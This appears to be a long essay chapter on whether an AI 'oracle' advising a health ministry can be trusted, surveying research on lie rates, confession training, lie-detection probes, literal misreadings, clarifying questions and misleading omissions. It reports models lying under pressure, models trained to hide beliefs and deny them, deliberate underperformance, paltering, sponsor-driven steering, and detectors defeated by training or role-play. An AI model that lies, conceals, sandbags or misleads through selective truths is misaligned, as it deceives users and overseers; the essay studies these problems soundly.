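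Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). These models date from early 2025 or before, so we can infer little from the percentages about the leading models of late 2026. The correlations are more useful, because they show that a model can gain knowledge without becoming more honest.

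The percentages also don't measure how often a model would lie to the ministry. In some test cases, the model is asked to write something that would mislead a third party, such as a false press statement, whereas the ministry would be asking in good faith for its own use. On the other hand, Ren and colleagues counted only false statements, so they would have missed an answer that was true but misleadingly selective.

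The researchers had some evidence that they were measuring real lies. When they took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its last reply had been honest, its answers agreed with the researchers' verdicts 83.6% of the time. Two simple treatments made one small model, Llama-2-13B, a little more honest. Adding an instruction to be honest raised its honesty score by 8.8 percentage points, and training that pushed its internal activity toward the pattern produced by honest prompts raised the score by 13.1 points.

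The test's weak point is its assumption that a model answers honestly when nobody pressures it. A model with a lasting reason to hide something would also hide it when asked neutral questions. A human simulator that held firm under pressure would get a perfect honesty score, because it would say what people think every time. Anthropic's alignment researchers similarly distinguish deception, which they treat as a failure that benchmarks such as MASK already measure, from latent knowledge, which they list among the problems that are hard to supervise.

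### Rewarding confessions

Another approach is to reward models for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. In the experiment, described in *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking to list, when asked, any violations in its latest response.

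Separating the reward for confession from the reward for the task is important because a model that loses points by admitting it cheated does better to keep quiet. If a model earns one point by cheating on a programming test, OpenAI lets it keep that point and gives it another reward for an honest confession. Boaz Barak and three OpenAI colleagues, in a passage that Willison quotes, compare this to an anonymous tip line that pays culprits for turning themselves in. They hypothesize that such training will produce "maximally honest confessions."

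Whether training a model to confess makes it honest depends on how the grader judges confessions. If the grader can detect only the shortcuts that leave traces, a model can get full marks by predicting what the grader will find, confessing to that and denying the rest. A true confession might even lose marks if the grader found no evidence for it. But telling the truth may be easier to learn than predicting what a grader will find, especially if graders vary. Confessions should therefore be a good way to find misconduct that developers could have found with more effort. It is harder to say how well they would work for misconduct that no grader could recognize.

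### Reading beliefs from the inside

If researchers can't tell what a model believes from its answers, they can look at its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) describes the aim as finding patterns in the activations that point to the truth even when the output is false. The usual tool is a probe, a simple formula that distinguishes honest statements from lies. Researchers fit it to activations recorded while the model makes statements they have labeled as one or the other.

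To test a lie-detecting probe, researchers need real lies, in which the model believes the opposite of what it says. These are hard to produce, because a model trained to say the sky is green might come to believe it, or might learn to say the words automatically. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven existing families of models trained to lie and found little evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said.

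The three, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, therefore trained 13 models of their own. Some act on a hidden belief that the user is female and deny it when asked. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, one of these uses the feminine forms. When the user asks directly, its written reasoning includes a decision to deny knowing, and it answers that it has no information about the user's gender. Other models fabricate academic citations, underperform on English-language math questions or flatter users who appear to be Anthropic researchers. To check that the beliefs went beyond the training examples, the researchers gave some models new tasks where the belief was relevant but not mentioned. The gender models acted on the belief in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with a newer one.

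Cooney and colleagues then compared four lie detectors. The first, a probe developed by the AI safety group Apollo Research, reads activations across the whole reply. The second, their own probe, reads activations as the model answers yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?" The third looks for a pattern that indicates lying in how strongly the model favors yes over no on 50 unrelated questions. The fourth is a language model that reads both the reasoning and the answer. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it labels honest, on which guessing gives 0.5.

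The three detectors that don't read the reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when models were prompted to lie about trivia. On the 13 trained models, Apollo's probe fell to 0.52, the detector that uses unrelated questions to 0.50 and the new probe to 0.65. The new probe scored 0.85 when a prompt rather than training produced the same secret about gender, so the training itself seems to have made the lies harder to detect.

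A score of 0.65 is little help in deciding whether to trust a particular answer. Suppose 100 of 2,000 answers are lies, and a detector correctly classifies 65% of both the lies and the honest answers. It flags 65 lies and 665 honest answers, so a flagged answer has only a 9% chance of being a lie. An unflagged answer still has almost a 3% chance, compared with 5% before the test. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors might contribute to a wider audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

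There are other reasons for caution. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who developed Apollo's probe, had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while falsely flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2%. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes tests of eight probes, including the "did you lie" one, on models playing characters who deny well-known facts, and reports that role-play can defeat them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, more elaborate maps of a network's internals have generally not beaten simpler methods at detecting lies.

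Encouragingly, across 31 models of very different sizes, all four lie detectors worked better on the more capable models. But the models lied because a prompt asked them to, and none had been trained to evade detection.

Some researchers try to recover what a model is hiding as well as detect that it is lying. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) used models trained to keep a secret, which in some cases was again the user's gender. The researchers know the secret here, so they can check whether they have recovered it. However, the models may have learned these secrets only shallowly. Cooney and colleagues found that the 2025 paper's model that was meant to believe its user was female still assumed a male user in 23% of their test cases.

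*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor certain subjects. Such a model may have learned about a forbidden event from its training text before its developers trained it not to discuss it, and researchers can check anything they recover against published histories. Censorship is closer to real concealment than a secret invented for an experiment. But the ministry would be looking for facts that nobody knows, unlike the censored facts, which people outside the model already know.

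### When models stop showing their reasoning

Of the four detectors, only the language model that read the reasoning did well on the trained models, with a score of 0.82. The selection of test cases favored this detector, because Cooney and colleagues had verified the hidden beliefs by inspecting the models' written reasoning and had discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

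Written reasoning can still be excellent evidence when it contains an admission like the gender model's. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Written reasoning with no sign of deception is some reassurance if the model would need to write out its working to deceive someone. A model that can do the same thinking without writing it down could produce the same text whether it was honest or deceptive.

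### Systems that know more than their testers

Evidence of lying remains useful even when a system is far more capable than its testers. If an oracle states a belief in one setting and contradicts it under pressure, or admits to a shortcut that leaves traces, testers can learn something about its honesty without knowing the right answer to the original question. Passing these tests is much weaker evidence that the oracle is honest. For example, developers trained the "did you lie" probe on questions about which country a famous city is in. The model and people agree on which answers to such questions are false, so the probe may have learned to recognize what the model believes is false or what people would call false. The developers can't find out which by testing it on more questions that people can answer.

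In the most relevant experiments, researchers give a model a belief and then test whether a detector can find it from the outside. The best detector that didn't read the model's reasoning scored 0.65. Even a perfect score would not show that a detector would work on a superhuman system, because the researchers chose the belief and could state it in one sentence, whereas a superhuman system might rely on concepts that people have never formed.

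A method that works for such systems would have to explain why the network gives its answers, without relying on people to recognize the right ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to develop one. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish predictions in which the diamond stays in the vault from predictions in which someone tampers with the cameras. ARC's current plan, which its executive director describes in *Returning to ARC* (2026), is to find step-by-step explanations of how a trained network produces its behavior and use them to predict what it will do in new situations. Such an explanation might reveal that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

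The plan assumes that explaining a network's behavior is not much harder than training the network to produce it. The director thinks this assumption is more likely false than true, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The work is at an early stage. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better ways to estimate the behavior of untrained networks, whose weights are random.

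## What happens when the system takes a question literally?

An oracle can answer honestly but interpret the question in a way the asker didn't intend. In the ministry's case, ending the testing program really would bring recorded cases down to zero. Preventing such answers is harder than it looks, because designers first have to decide what they want instead of a literally true answer.

### Why strict truth is the wrong target

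Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed this problem in 2012, in a section of *Thinking inside the box* on measuring an oracle's accuracy. If designers reward literal truth, the oracle could respond to a question about who will win an election by listing the positions of atoms. The list might be true, and someone could in principle work out the winner from it, but it wouldn't answer the question.

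Rewarding strict truth also encourages evasive answers. Few ordinary statements are exactly true. "The vaccine prevents infection" is false for some patients, and "the government will lose" is uncertain until the votes are counted. An oracle that loses points for every inaccuracy scores best by replying "undetermined" to nearly everything. Designers could instead reward simple answers, but then the oracle would answer "yes" or "no" to questions where neither is accurate, such as whether last year's health policy worked.

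People want informative accuracy, meaning an answer that is correct, understandable and addresses what they asked. Whether an answer is understandable depends on the person, so a virologist and a minister need different explanations of how a vaccine works. Armstrong and his co-authors called the general problem "AI-complete," meaning as hard as building a full AI. A program that scored answers for informative accuracy would have to account for what the words meant, what the asker already knew and which simplifications would mislead them.

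A second AI could translate people's questions into precise terms for a literal oracle and its answers into plain language, but this AI would face the same problem of interpretation. Its translations would have to match what people mean, and its designers would still need a way to tell a good translation from a bad one. They would also have to trust it, because people would read only its version of the answers.

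Language models have made the problem look easier than it did in 2012. They learned to give understandable answers from human text and people's ratings, so nobody had to write a formula for an understandable answer. But raters reward answers that seem informative to them, so this solution has the same problem with evaluators described above.

### One question, reworded

Sterilizing everyone is an accurate answer to "How do I most reduce the number of future human deaths?", but so is killing everyone now. If *N* people are alive and *B* more will be born, there will be *N* + *B* future deaths. Barring immortality, a plan can change only *B*, and both sterilization and killing everyone would reduce it to zero. An oracle that takes the question literally therefore has no reason to prefer the less violent plan.

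The asker can keep adding conditions:

| Words added to the question | What they rule out | What still satisfies the question |
|---|---|---|
| "over the next 50 years" | Killing everyone now, which causes as many early deaths as possible | Ending births, or postponing deaths to year 51 at any cost |
| "without lowering the number of births" | Sterilizing everyone | Confining everyone to a safe room for 50 years |
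| "without forcing anyone to do anything" | Compulsory confinement | Frightening people into confining themselves |
| "using only methods people would approve of if they understood them" | The scare campaign | Different plans, depending on whose approval counts and who does the explaining |

Each of the first three conditions closes a gap the asker has just noticed, and there is no reason to think the list would ever be complete. Even the word "human" leaves a gap, because a plan to genetically alter everyone into another species would reduce human deaths without killing anybody. Conditions can also rule out measures the asker would probably have accepted. A ban on force, for example, excludes quarantines and speed limits.

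The condition about approval can cover methods that the asker never thought of, because it doesn't list forbidden methods. But to apply it, the oracle has to predict what people would think of each plan, which requires the knowledge of human values that a literal reader was supposed not to need.

Conditions on how the oracle does its work have the same weakness. In the LessWrong discussion *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, one participant suggests starting each question with "Consuming no more than 100 kWh of energy." Others reply that 100 kWh might be enough to create a new system that does the work and returns the answer. Energy also isn't destroyed when a machine uses it, so the oracle has to decide what "consuming" means. Another participant proposes first asking the oracle whether it will need more than 10²⁷ atoms to answer a question, then realizes that it might say yes even for "What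 is 1 + 1?" if it counts the sun as its power source. A circuit breaker is a better way to limit the machine's own electricity, because it doesn't depend on how the oracle interprets a sentence.

### Understanding what someone meant

A system that takes questions literally is dangerous because it may exploit anything the asker forgot to mention. But a system that works out what the asker intended must know a great deal about what people value and answer accordingly, which is much of what a safe agent needs. Yudkowsky's objection to oracles, described earlier, rests on this second point.

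The objection goes too far, because an oracle only has to work out what one person wanted from one question. It doesn't have to settle conflicts between everyone's wishes, or keep judging correctly through thousands of actions that nobody reviews. If it misreads the question, the result is a text answer, and a person may notice the mistake before anyone acts on it.

A system can also understand what an asker intends without caring about it, as a con artist understands what the victim wants. Today's language models can easily tell that someone who asks how to reduce deaths doesn't want humanity to die out, but designers still have to make the system use that understanding when it chooses an answer. For an oracle without goals, this may require only training that rewards answering the question as the asker meant it, which is less than an agent needs.

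But such training works only when the asker has already decided what they want. A ministry that asks how to stop an epidemic may never have considered whether it would close the borders for a year. The oracle can't infer a decision that the ministry hasn't made, so it has to ask the ministry, offer several plans or make the choice itself.

OpenAI has tried to set a policy for such cases in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026. The new version is founded on faithfulness to human intent and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Under the Spec, a person's words are strong evidence of what they want, and other evidence can add to them, whereas a literal reader treats the words as a complete definition of the task.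 Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a new subsection on how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to work out what a person wants.

The Spec also warns against inferring too much from a request. In a passage that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants," because it replaces the person's judgment with its own. If a user might later regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can say so, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made. An oracle that followed this policy would tell the ministry that ending the tests would lower only the number of recorded cases, and ask whether the ministry wanted fewer infections.

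This is a sensible policy for an oracle, but it leaves the hardest judgment to the model. "Ordinarily" implies exceptions, and a model has to infer people's intentions to recognize one. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully meet the new Spec.

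### Do current models ask what people mean?

Experiments on agents suggest that current models follow stated limits but often miss unstated ones. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 48 computer tasks to five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, each in four scaffolds. When the instructions included all the restrictions, the agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and respected the restrictions in 98.7%. When the instructions omitted the restrictions, the agents still completed 77.5% of the tasks but respected the intended limits in only 4.7% of runs, and none of those runs completed the task.

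It is harsh to fault an agent for breaking a rule that nobody gave it, though a careful employee might have guessed some of these rules, such as staying away from stored credentials. The more informative result is that the agents rarely asked questions. Huang and colleagues estimate that only 3.2% of the runs with missing restrictions would have succeeded even if people had fully answered every question the agents asked.

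Systems that write research reports are closer to an oracle. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from research questions and gave both versions to three such systems. One question was about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy with an inhaled drug, tranexamic acid. When the researchers left out the surgery, one system wrote mainly about people coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score for covering what the original asker needed fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the benchmarks, removing all the important details lowered average scores by 26% to 65%.

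Part of that drop was unavoidable, since no system can recover a detail it wasn't given, but a system can flag that something is missing. On the vaguest questions, the system built on GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, and the other two did so in 2% or fewer. The citations supported the reports' claims about as often as before, so checking them would not have shown a reader that the report addressed the wrong question.

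Models sometimes notice that a question is ambiguous but don't say so. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 general-knowledge questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked the question, even the models most inclined to seek clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The 60% to 80% range somewhat overstates the models' ability to recognize ambiguity, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. Still, the gap is a small-scale example of understanding without caring. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards models for answers people rate as useful and gives them little reason to reveal doubts.

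A model can miss some readings of a question. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the 2016 film has no reason to ask which film the person means. More capable models knew more of the valid answers to such questions, but even the best one missed many. A superhuman oracle may instead know of readings that the asker couldn't tell apart without a long explanation.

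Telling a model to ask more often can also make it ask needless questions. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, had models talk to a simulated user who answered only from a fixed list of preferences. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation about general-knowledge questions. An instruction to seek clarification reduced this to 0.28, but repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation. The share of conversations with no wrong assumptions and no pointless questions fell from 32% to 25%.

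The 32% is unimpressive. The test covered all 3,649 readings of its 1,142 questions, so a model that always picked one reading per question would be right about 31% of the time. Real users usually mean the most obvious reading, so guessing should work better for them than it did in this test. A more carefully written prompt about when to ask raised GPT-5.4's share of clean conversations to 39%.

Training can change the behavior much more. An agent described in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a clarifying question before answering 85.6% of vague instructions, and it correctly judged whether clarification was necessary for about 84% of all instructions, clear or vague. Ordinary models' reluctance to ask therefore seems to come largely from how developers train them. A developer of an oracle for health ministries could accept many more clarifying questions than a chatbot developer, because an extra minute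 of conversation matters very little compared with carrying out the wrong vaccination plan.

### What the asker can do

The asker can also ask questions. With an honest oracle, the follow-up questions mentioned earlier should catch most crude misreadings.

Follow-up questions help less when the asker can't read the answer. An oracle might answer the question about deaths with a genetic sequence. If the asker then says, "How would I use that?", a literal oracle might tell them to email the sequence to a university laboratory, along with a persuasive argument for making it. The asker would then know how to carry out the plan without knowing what it does. The oracle can also take follow-up questions literally. If the minister asks, "Is this vaccine safe?", the oracle might truthfully say yes because the vaccine is safe for most people, even though the minister was thinking of pregnant women.

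Another way to leave less to interpretation is to ask only for the probabilities of precisely defined events. For example, the ministry could ask for the probability that the national registry will list more than 10,000 new cases with test dates in March, rather than whether the epidemic will be "under control by spring", which could mean many things. Everyone who can read the registry would understand the first question in nearly the same way. The oracle doesn't need to know what the ministry considers a good outcome to answer it, and anyone can score the forecast once March is over.

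The ministry now has to do the interpreting itself. It cares about infections but has asked about registry entries, so if it picks the policy with the lowest probability, it may once again end the testing program. It can guard against this by also asking about other events, such as hospital admissions, deaths from any cause and the number of tests, though whether a formal statement captures what people meant is a separate problem. Comparing 20 policies on 15 such events takes 300 probabilities, which a fast oracle could supply in moments. But these answers won't cover a policy's worst effect if nobody at the ministry thought to ask about it.

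## When does a true answer leave out something that matters?

A good adviser tells the minister a plan's worst effect without being asked. The ministry wants its oracle to do the same, but no oracle can mention everything. A vaccine has a color, a shipping weight and a chemical structure, and every person who receives it has a medical history. Any answer short enough to read leaves out nearly all of these facts, usually without harm. An answer can therefore be complete only by some standard of which facts matter.

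### Complete for which decision?

The most useful standard, which the ministry already relies on, is whether an omitted fact would change the asker's decision. An oracle can't report what it doesn't know, so its answer counts as complete if it leaves out no such fact that it knows. It can leave out the vaccine's color but not its danger to pregnant women. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, apply a similar standard to customer-service agents. They look for information that the user probably lacks and needs for the next decision, such as a constraint, a consequence or a correction of a misunderstanding.

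The definition has to consider omitted facts together, because one fact can change how much another matters. Suppose the oracle omits that a vaccine often gives children a fever, and also that a cheap drug prevents the fever. Learning only the first fact might lead the ministry to reject the vaccine, while learning both would leave its decision unchanged. It is therefore better to call an answer complete if the ministry does the same thing after reading it as it would do if it understood everything relevant that the oracle knows.

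This version also covers answers that bury a fact. If a 400-page answer mentions pregnant women on page 310, the ministry may vaccinate them anyway, so the answer is incomplete even though it contains the warning. But an oracle that has never learned of the danger can give a complete answer that does a lot of harm.

To apply the standard, the oracle has to know the asker's aims. Suppose a vaccine would prevent 50 deaths and cause 10. A ministry that counts all deaths equally would use it whether or not it heard about the 10. A ministry that considers causing a death six times as bad as failing to prevent one would refuse if it knew about them, since 6 × 10 is more than 50. An oracle that isn't sure which ministry it is advising should mention the 10 deaths. But it can't mention every fact that might matter to somebody, so it still has to guess what this ministry cares about.

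An oracle that can work out which facts would change the ministry's decision could also steer that decision by leaving some of them out.

### How far selection can go

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow calculated how much a person can gain, without lying, by choosing what someone else learns. In their main example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely, so without evidence she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor's investigations always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30.

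The prosecutor can do better by choosing a less informative investigation, for instance through his choice of witnesses and forensic tests. He has to report the result truthfully. Suppose his test flags every guilty defendant and a share *x* of the innocent ones. The probability that a flagged defendant is guilty is then

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*).

Suppose the test flags every guilty defendant and a fraction *x* of the innocent ones. A flagged defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty as long as 0.7*x* is no more than 0.3, so the prosecutor sets *x* to 3/7. The test then flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and the judge convicts all 60.

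No test can get him convictions for more than 60% of defendants. The judge's probability of guilt after the test must still average 30% across all defendants, because a test that raises it for some has to lower it for others. If she convicts a share *c* of them, each at a probability of 50% or more, the average is at least 0.5*c*. So 0.5*c* can't exceed 0.3, which means *c* can't exceed 0.6.

The reports don't reduce the number of mistakes the judge makes. She convicts 30 innocent people, and she would also have made 30 mistakes if she had heard no evidence and acquitted everyone. Yet every report was true, and she knew that the prosecutor had designed the test to get convictions.

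The model assumes that the judge reasons perfectly, knows how the test works, starts from the same 30% as the prosecutor and considers a wrongful conviction no worse than a wrongful acquittal. It also assumes that the prosecutor commits to the test before he sees the result. If the judge required a 90% probability of guilt, the same calculation would limit convictions to 0.3 / 0.9, or about 33%. Robertson extended the model to judges who especially dread convicting the innocent and found that the prosecutor still gains unless he underestimates that dread. For example, if he aims to convince the judge that guilt is 50% probable and she requires 51%, she convicts nobody.

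The same arithmetic applies to an oracle that chooses the laboratory test for 100 drugs, of which 30 work, and prefers the ministry to approve them. The ministry could approve 60 drugs, half of them useless, after reading only true reports. The assumption about commitment may suit an oracle better than a person, because a trained model that nobody changes keeps following the same rule, and the ministry could learn something about that rule from past answers. A ministry that doesn't know the rule has less protection. If it took every flag as proof that a drug works, the oracle could get all 100 approved by flagging them all.

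The model is less useful for open-ended plans. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a post applying the model to AI, the economist Tadepalli points out that the possible states of the world are difficult to list. A drug either works or doesn't, but nobody can list every way a plan to end an epidemic might turn out. The 60% figure therefore shows that selection can steer even a careful listener, but it doesn't show how far a real oracle would steer a real ministry.

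### When silence gives the answer away

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the prosecutor can't do any better by hiding bad results, provided the judge knows which test he chose and can verify anything he reports. Kamenica (2019) restates the result in a review of the field. The prosecutor's advantage comes from choosing what to find out. If he then hides a result, the judge can draw conclusions from his silence.

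In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied this kind of silence in speakers who must tell the truth but can leave things out. Suppose a vaccine protects 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of people, each equally likely as far as the ministry knows. The oracle knows the figure, can prove it, and tries to make the ministry think as highly of the vaccine as possible. If the oracle always stayed silent, the ministry would assume the average, 70%, so an oracle with a figure of 80% or 90% would reveal it. The ministry would then take silence to mean 50%, 60% or 70%, which average 60%, so an oracle with a figure of 70% would reveal that too. That leaves 50% and 60%, which average 55%, so an oracle with a figure of 60% would also reveal it. Through this process, which economists call unravelling, the ministry can infer from silence that the figure is 50%.

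It fails if the ministry doesn't know whether the oracle has the figure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the oracle doesn't know it. Silence may now be innocent, and an oracle with bad news can hide behind that possibility. Working through the same steps, the process stops with the oracle revealing 70% or more and hiding 50% and 60%. The ministry's best estimate after silence is then

(0.5 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% + 0.1 × 60%) / 0.7, or about 66%.

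So it will overestimate the vaccine by 16 percentage points when the true figure is 50%, despite reasoning correctly.

A superhuman oracle makes the other conditions hard to meet as well. The ministry may be unable to verify what the oracle tells it. It may also not know which outcome the oracle prefers, and an oracle that wanted the vaccine rejected would hide high figures. Most importantly, the ministry has to notice that something is missing. A minister who asked how well the vaccine works will notice if the answer gives no figure, but won't notice that it leaves out pregnant women without having thought about them. The ministry can't solve this by assuming the worst about everything an answer omits, because that would rule out every plan.

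Part of the argument still holds if the oracle is honest. The ministry can ask, "Do you know how well it works?", and the oracle can't pretend not to know. But this helps only with facts the ministry thinks to ask about.

There is some evidence that language models take account of what a listener already knows. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a simulated trader that has acted on an inside tip and must tell its manager whether it had non-public information. When no money depended on the reply, a Gemma model's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher if the manager didn't already know about it, and a Qwen model's was 13 points higher. The concealing reply was a plain "No," which is a lie rather than an omission. A follow-up on the researchers' wording of the manager's beliefs was inconclusive.

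### Should a rule against falsehood cover misleading truths?

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, distinguish two standards for what AI systems say. A broadly truthful system avoids lies, doesn't use true statements to mislead, is clear and informative, and admits the limits of its knowledge. A narrowly truthful system only avoids stating falsehoods, and can nearly always stay silent. They want AI to be broadly truthful but propose enforcing the narrow standard by banning "negligent falsehoods," statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as too likely to be false. They argue that the broad standard is so vague that developers wouldn't know what it required and nobody could judge violations fairly.

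A buyer who loses money through a misleading truth is no better off than one who loses it through a lie, which is the case for penalizing both. If a rule punishes only falsehoods, a system trained to make sales can learn to create the same mistaken belief with true statements. Evans and colleagues expect AI to get better at misleading people without breaking any fixed rule, and suggest raising the standard over time.

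People are already subject to rules that cover more than false statements. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of models competing for customers, notes that US consumer law can reach sales claims that mislead without being clearly false, such as a pitch that vaguely promises "high-quality materials." *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes holding AI advisers to the duties of a fiduciary, a person such as a trustee who must act in someone else's interest. An assistant whose owner takes money from payday lenders would then have to disclose those payments when a user asked about loans.

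Somebody still has to decide when an omission misleads. *RCMN* (2026) defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence supports, so whoever decides needs the evidence. The annotators for *AuditFraudBench* (2026), a test on company filings, had regulators' findings or corrected accounts, so they could mark a passage as misleading if it credited growth to customer demand when the company had booked revenue too early. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares news previews with the full stories, which serve as the evidence. A rule against misleading truths is therefore practical for a chatbot that sells flights, but much harder to enforce on an oracle with information nobody else has.

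### What models leave out

Many tests of deception don't count omissions. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), for example, instructs its grader that omission is not a false claim. That makes grading easier, but a model could pass by leaving out whatever is inconvenient.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. They studied small Llama models in a simulated shop where the assistant could see the products' features but the customer could see only the prices. Training on customers' immediate satisfaction increased paltering by 57.8% and made it more damaging. On the researchers' scale of how much customers benefited from their choices, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before the training and 0.89 after. The loss from unsupported claims barely changed (0.58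 before and 0.53 after). Meanwhile, the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

These models are old and weak, and another language model identified the paltering. Its judgments matched those of the majority of human judges fairly well, but the judges often disagreed with one another. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the models being weak, because a customer who rates an answer straight away can't penalize it for leaving out a fact they haven't heard.

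In a test of newer models, outright omission was rare. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.4, six facts about a product or policy, three favorable and three adverse. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with a goal, such as enrolling more families in a health plan. Across 160 scenarios, the neutral summaries included 99.6% of the adverse facts, and those written for an institution included 98.5%.

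The goal mostly changed the presentation. Favorable facts came before adverse ones in about 11% more of the possible pairings, and all 12 models used more flattering wording. In one summary, an $8,900 annual limit on a family's costs became "just $8,900," and a refusal to cover most care outside the plan's network became an "emergency safety net." Readers judged the goal-driven summary more misleading 56% of the time in the 25 pairs with the most measured distortion, and 14% of the time in the 25 pairs with the least.

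The low rate of omission is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers gave each model six short facts, which fit easily into one summary. An oracle asked about a vaccine would have to leave out almost all the information it has.

Models also leave things out for no apparent reason. In one example from Li and colleagues, a customer wants to cancel a garden hose, but the shop can only cancel the whole order. One agent explains this, and the customer keeps the order. Another agent, which the researchers had made to reason privately before each step, doesn't mention it, and the customer confirms the cancellation. To test whether such omissions cause failures, the researchers took 214 failed conversations and restored information that had appeared in a successful conversation about the same task. The agent's first consequential action became correct in 11.7% of the cases where it had been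 wrong, compared with 6.1% when they only made the reply longer. Restoring the information fixed hardly any more tasks overall (20.3% against 19.0%), so omission was only one of several problems.

Commercial pressure has larger effects. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which a travel assistant is told that some airlines sponsor the site, then sees a sponsored flight and another that costs about half as much. Ten openly available models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. In a variant where the user had already chosen the cheaper flight, the models often brought up the sponsored one anyway, and in 72% of those cases they didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship. Users of real assistants may have even less information. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) notes that an assistant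 asked for a doctor or a nursing home often gives only three names, whereas a search engine would return pages to compare.

A system can hold back ability as well as facts. An oracle might offer its third-best plan and describe it accurately, without claiming that it was the best. For their lie-detection study, Cooney, Africa and Irving trained some models to do badly on math questions in English on purpose. A tester could expose such a model by asking the same questions in another language, in which it doesn't hold back. But these models underperformed because researchers had trained them to, so their behavior is little evidence of how often models underperform without such training. Testers of a superhuman oracle may also have no better performance to compare its answers against.

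### Asking for what is missing

The simplest remedy is to ask, "What would I most want to know before acting on this?" This applies the decision-based standard directly. An oracle that hasn't been asked this can leave out the vaccine's danger to pregnant women without lying, but once asked, it would be lying if it named the storage temperature as the most important fact while believing that the danger matters more to the ministry. The ministry can repeat the question until the answers no longer affect its decision. It should also say what it cares about, since even an honest oracle may guess wrong.

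Evans and colleagues suggest asking the system whether a day of independent research would change the asker's mind. The ministry could check the oracle's predictions by doing that research for a random sample of answers. If 5% of the oracle's answers would fail such a check, researching 20 of them gives a 64% chance of finding at least one failure. However, a day's research won't uncover a danger that only the oracle could have discovered.

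The ministry can also ask for the strongest case against the answer. This depends less on how well the oracle understands the ministry's values, because the oracle can look for every serious objection without knowing which ones will matter to the ministry. But a case can be made against any plan, even the best one, so the ministry has to judge how strong the case is. An oracle whose goal is to get its plan adopted could also write a weak case on purpose. Asking for cases of the same length against several plans would help, as would giving the job to a second system that is rewarded for exposing omissions.

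Instructions given in advance also help. Giannouris and colleagues told two small models not to omit, soften or amplify the facts, which cut the slant in the models' wording by roughly two thirds. Li and colleagues made GPT-4o reason privately, and telling it to disclose whatever the user needs for a decision raised its success rate from 52.3% to 57.6%.

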